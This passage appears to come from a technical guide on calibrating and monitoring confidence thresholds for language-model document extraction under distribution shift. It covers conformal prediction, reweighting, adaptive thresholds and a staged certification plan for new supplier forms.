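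Comparing models can expose some of these errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) runs the first model's answer through a second model and measures either how improbable the answer is under the second model or how uncertain that model is. This takes one pass through the second model, and on three text benchmarks it was a better signal of correctness than the first model's own uncertainty. On a scanned form, the second model would also have to read the page, and it could make the same mistake.

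*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes an alarm for changes in the error rate rather than in the inputs. That is the right target, but Zhang and colleagues note that label-free methods can limit false alarms only by making hard-to-check assumptions about the deployed model's calibration. Drift often breaks that calibration. If the finance department redefines "total", none of the signals in the table will change. Audits are therefore still necessary, though the signals are useful for deciding where to audit.

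### When the provider changes the model

A model update can shift every score even when the documents stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured a mild version of this with eight small open models. They kept the questions and each model's training fixed and changed only the numerical precision and the temperature, which controls how much probability goes to the most likely answers.

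They set cut-offs so that prediction sets should contain the right answer 90% of the time, then applied those cut-offs with 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. The table shows how often the sets contained the right answer, averaged over the models.

| Questions | Cut-off from the same settings | Cut-off from other settings, average | Cut-off from other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
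| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

For example, with two possible answers, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds, so a score of 0.80 (4 to 1) becomes 0.94 (16 to 1). With a threshold of 0.90, that output would go to a reviewer before the change but be accepted after it, although the answer is the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no way to predict the effect from the settings because it varied so much between models and datasets. They didn't test a new version of a commercial provider's model, which may also change the parameters and therefore the ranking of outputs.

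A business can keep the model version fixed where the provider allows it, and store the version, prompt and settings with each threshold. It can also keep a few hundred labelled reference pages and run them through the pipeline regularly. If the scores on these pages change, the cause is the model or the software. If they stay the same while live scores change, the documents have changed. Before a planned upgrade, the business should run the new version on recent labelled pages and recertify the threshold.

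An update might also remove the probabilities from the interface. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) offers a workaround for yes-or-no questions if the interface lets the user add a number to the model's raw score for a chosen token. Adding −ln(*t*/(1 − *t*)) to the score for "yes" makes the model answer "yes" only if its original probability was at least *t*. For a threshold of 0.90, the number is −2.2. Plaud and colleagues use one such query per labelled example to fit a temperature. Routing depends only on whether a confidence score passes the threshold, so the same method could also apply the routing threshold.

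### Reweighting old labels

When the mix of documents changes, a business may be able to reuse its old labels by giving more weight to those that resemble the new documents. The weight for a document with features *x* is the ratio of how common such documents are now to how common they were in the calibration set. One can estimate it by training a classifier to tell new documents from old ones:

*w*(*x*) = [P(new | *x*) / P(old | *x*)] × (number of old documents / number of new documents).

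Suppose a calibration set has 900 printed fields and 100 handwritten ones, and the current stream is half and half. Printed fields get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and handwritten ones get 0.5/0.1 = 5. If the pipeline accepts both types at the same rate, with error rates of 1% and 6%, the estimated error rate among accepted fields is 1.5% before reweighting and 3.5% after. The business can therefore raise the threshold before anyone labels a new page.

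The estimate is now less precise because it depends heavily on the 100 handwritten fields. The effective sample size is (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², which here is 1,000² / 2,778, or 360 instead of 1,000.

Reweighting assumes that the old set contains documents like the new ones and that an output with given features is as likely to be wrong as before. A completely new form violates the first assumption. The shareholding notices in the VERDICT test probably violated the second, since signals that had indicated a correct evidence box on invoices no longer did on the notices.

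*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to prediction sets. The method computes the weights from a numerical summary of each question's meaning and reserves some weight for an answer worse than any seen so far. This reserve grows as fewer old examples resemble the new ones. With a 90% target and an effective sample below nine, every set includes all possible answers, so a document pipeline would have to send everything to reviewers.

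One study tested 16 open models on 17 exam subjects, setting the cut-off on one subject and applying it to another, across all 272 pairs. With ordinary cut-offs, every model had pairs on which its sets of candidate answers contained the right answer far less than 90% of the time, and several models missed that target on more than half the pairs. Reweighting raised the median share of sets containing the right answer for all 16 models and made the sets modestly larger, but some pairs still missed the target. The theoretical guarantee allows for a shortfall that depends on how differently the scores behave in the new subject, which nobody can measure without new labels.

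### Adjusting the threshold as errors arrive

Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about how the documents change. It moves the threshold after every checked output. In a form suited to routing, the rule is

new threshold = old threshold + γ(*e* − α),

where *e* is 1 if the accepted output was wrong and 0 if it was right, α is the target error rate and γ is the step size. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.001, an error raises the threshold by 0.00099 and a correct output lowers it by 0.00001, so it takes 99 correct outputs to cancel one error.

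After *n* accepted outputs, the steps add up to a total rise in the threshold of γ × (errors − α*n*). A threshold that starts at 0.80 can rise by only about 0.20 before the pipeline accepts nothing. With γ = 0.001, the number of errors above the target is therefore at most about 0.20/0.001, or 200, however the documents change. Over 100,000 accepted outputs, that adds at most about 0.2 percentage points to the error rate. But all 200 errors could come in one week. A larger γ makes the threshold react faster but also fluctuate more.

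*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that methods of this kind typically assume the right answer becomes known every time. Document review provides answers only for rejected outputs, so the rule needs an audit of accepted ones. If the audit checks each accepted output with probability *p*, dividing the step by *p* corrects for the unchecked outputs, as in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (2025) and *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024). At *p* = 5%, one audited error raises the threshold by about 0.02, since it stands for 20 errors. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a bound for feedback that is often lost. Adapted to this example, the bound adds 1/*p*, or 20, to the 200 excess errors and limits only the average number of excess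 errors over possible audits.

The routing version can also get stuck. If the threshold rises above every score, no accepted outputs remain to audit, so nothing lowers the threshold again. Someone then has to reset it using the reviewers' labels.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) tested a more elaborate method on GPT-5.4. The model answers a question or abstains, and the only feedback is whether each answer it gave was right. The method keeps a probability for each of 1,000 possible thresholds. It uses feedback on an answer to update the probability of every threshold that would have let that answer through, so it learns faster than if it updated only the threshold in use.

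In streams of 60,000 questions with a 10% error target, 7.0% of the answers given were wrong when 20% of the questions came from the harder of two datasets, and 13.8% were wrong when 80% did. Across GPT-5.4 and a small Llama model, the error rate was about 16% to 21% on the harder dataset and 5% to 7% on the easier one. A threshold that adapts to the whole stream can therefore keep the average error rate near the target while the rate for one supplier's documents stays far above it.

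The method also needs a lot of feedback. In a simulated conversation, the error rate fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with about 19% without abstaining. An audit of 300 fields a week would take 50 weeks to check that many outputs. In the tests on the two question datasets, the feedback came from GPT-5.4-nano, which disagreed with human judgements on about 8% of a sample. That is nearly as high as the 10% error target, so the true error rates may differ from the reported ones.

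### Scores that fall with distance

Another remedy builds unfamiliarity into the score. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, replaces the usual formula that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the raw score for option *i*, the new probability is

(2 + *q*)^(*d* × *z*ᵢ) / Σ (2 + *q*)^(*d* × *z*ⱼ), summed over all options *j*.

Similarity, *q*, is the number of training examples in a row, starting with the one nearest to the input, that have the predicted label and were classified correctly. Distance, *d*, runs from 1 for an input right next to a training example to 0 for one farther from the training examples than anything in the calibration set.

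For a yes-or-no question with raw scores of 3 and 0, the usual formula gives the first option a probability of 0.95. With *q* = 50 and *d* = 0.8, the new formula gives over 0.999. With *q* = 0 and *d* = 0.2, the probability drops to 0.60, and with *d* = 0 it is 0.50, however high the raw score.

Schmaltz tested the method on judging whether film reviews were positive, then on social media posts. An output needed a score of at least 0.95 to pass, and the full method added conditions on similarity. The table shows results for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini.

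| Score | Film reviews: coverage | Film reviews: accepted error rate | Posts: coverage | Posts: accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 98% | 7% | 96% | 22% |
| With temperature scaling | 90% | 5% | 79% | 16% |
| Extra trained layer, usual formula | 84% | 1% | 9% | 15% |
| Similarity, distance and magnitude | 68% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

The new score stopped almost all the errors on posts by rejecting almost all the posts. Its 0% error rate was measured on only the few dozen it accepted. This is safe for a new document type, but it automates almost nothing until someone labels examples. Schmaltz suggests that new labelled examples could be added to the comparison set without retraining, which would bring later documents of that type closer to the set.

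The method needs access to the model's internals and a fixed list of labels, so it suits sorting documents better than copying out names and amounts. It would also miss a page that looks familiar but has a different meaning.

### Bringing in a new supplier form

Saeed and colleagues give each known type of input its own certified threshold. Unfamiliar inputs, and all inputs after an alarm, get the stricter of two general thresholds. With a 10% error target, the error rate exceeded the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests when they thresholded their learned score, compared with 5 to 15 when they thresholded the model's highest probability. Choosing the threshold by type of input made little difference.

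When a new form arrives, it is safer to review everything at first, because a strict threshold is not enough protection. At VERDICT's threshold of 0.90, 18.1% of the accepted fields in shareholding notices were still wrong. For example, a new supplier might send 100 forms a week with ten fields each to a business that wants at most 1% of accepted fields to be wrong.

1. **Review everything for two weeks.** The pipeline recognises the supplier or the unfamiliar layout and sends every field to a person. This gives 200 forms and 2,000 labelled fields.
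2. **Recalibrate on 60 of the forms.** These 600 fields are for adjusting the score and choosing one candidate threshold. As the VERDICT results showed, about 120 fields can be enough to improve the ranking but can also make it worse, so the business should hold some of the 60 forms back to compare the old and new scores.
3. **Certify the threshold on the other 140.** Suppose it accepts 980 of their 1,400 fields, and two are wrong. To allow for the clustering that Gurram found on receipts, the business halves both numbers. One error in 490 just passes, because the Clopper-Pearson bound requires 473.
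4. **Release the accepted fields gradually**, and keep checking a random share of them.

Three errors among the 980 fields would have failed the certification step, and a form with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass only about 13% of the time, even if errors were independent. If certification fails, the business can collect new forms and try again, but a second attempt at the same confidence level raises the chance of wrongly passing a bad threshold from 5% to as much as 10%.

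At this threshold, about 700 fields a week pass. The release could go as follows, with a return to full review if errors reach the limit.

| Week | Passing fields used without review | Passing fields checked | Error limit | Chance of reaching it at 1% | Chance of reaching it at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 | 525 | 11 | 2% | 92% |
| 4 | 350 | 350 | 8 | 3% | 83% |
| 5 onwards | 400 | 300 | 7 | 3% | 80% |

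These chances assume independent errors, so clustered errors will cause more false alarms. From the fifth week, people still check 600 of the 1,000 fields: 300 that fail the threshold and 300 for the audit. This saves only 40% of the checking until the form has a long enough record to join the general audit, where its fields can be sampled less often and weighted accordingly.

Certification may never be worth the effort for a small supplier. It takes about 600 passing fields even with no errors, and five forms a month would give only about 35, so the review would take about 17 months. Such forms are better left with reviewers.

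The business should return to full review if errors reach the limit, the scores on its reference pages change, the provider replaces the model, someone edits the prompt or a field definition, or the layout of the supplier's forms changes. It should switch before investigating, since an unnecessary week of review wastes only labour.

The business also needs to recheck the fields it has already accepted. With seven errors in an audit of 300, there are probably about nine more among the 400 fields nobody checked that week, and there may be others from earlier weeks. A week of full review then provides about 700 labels for passing fields. These would contain about seven errors at a 1% error rate and about 21 at 3%, so a false alarm is usually easy to recognise. If the form has really changed, the business starts again from the first step, using only labels collected after the change.

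Retraining the model on the new labels needs a similar safeguard. Saeed and colleagues keep an update only if it does significantly better on held-out examples of the new type and loses no more than five points of accuracy on the old ones. Suppose there are 22 held-out fields that only one of the two versions gets right, and the new version is right on 15 of them. If the versions were equally accurate, the new one would do at least that well by chance about 7% of the time, which is within their 10% limit. On the smaller Qwen model, their full procedure was more accurate than the other training methods they tried. On the larger one, the cautious rule made it 0.4 to 1.4 points less accurate than those methods.
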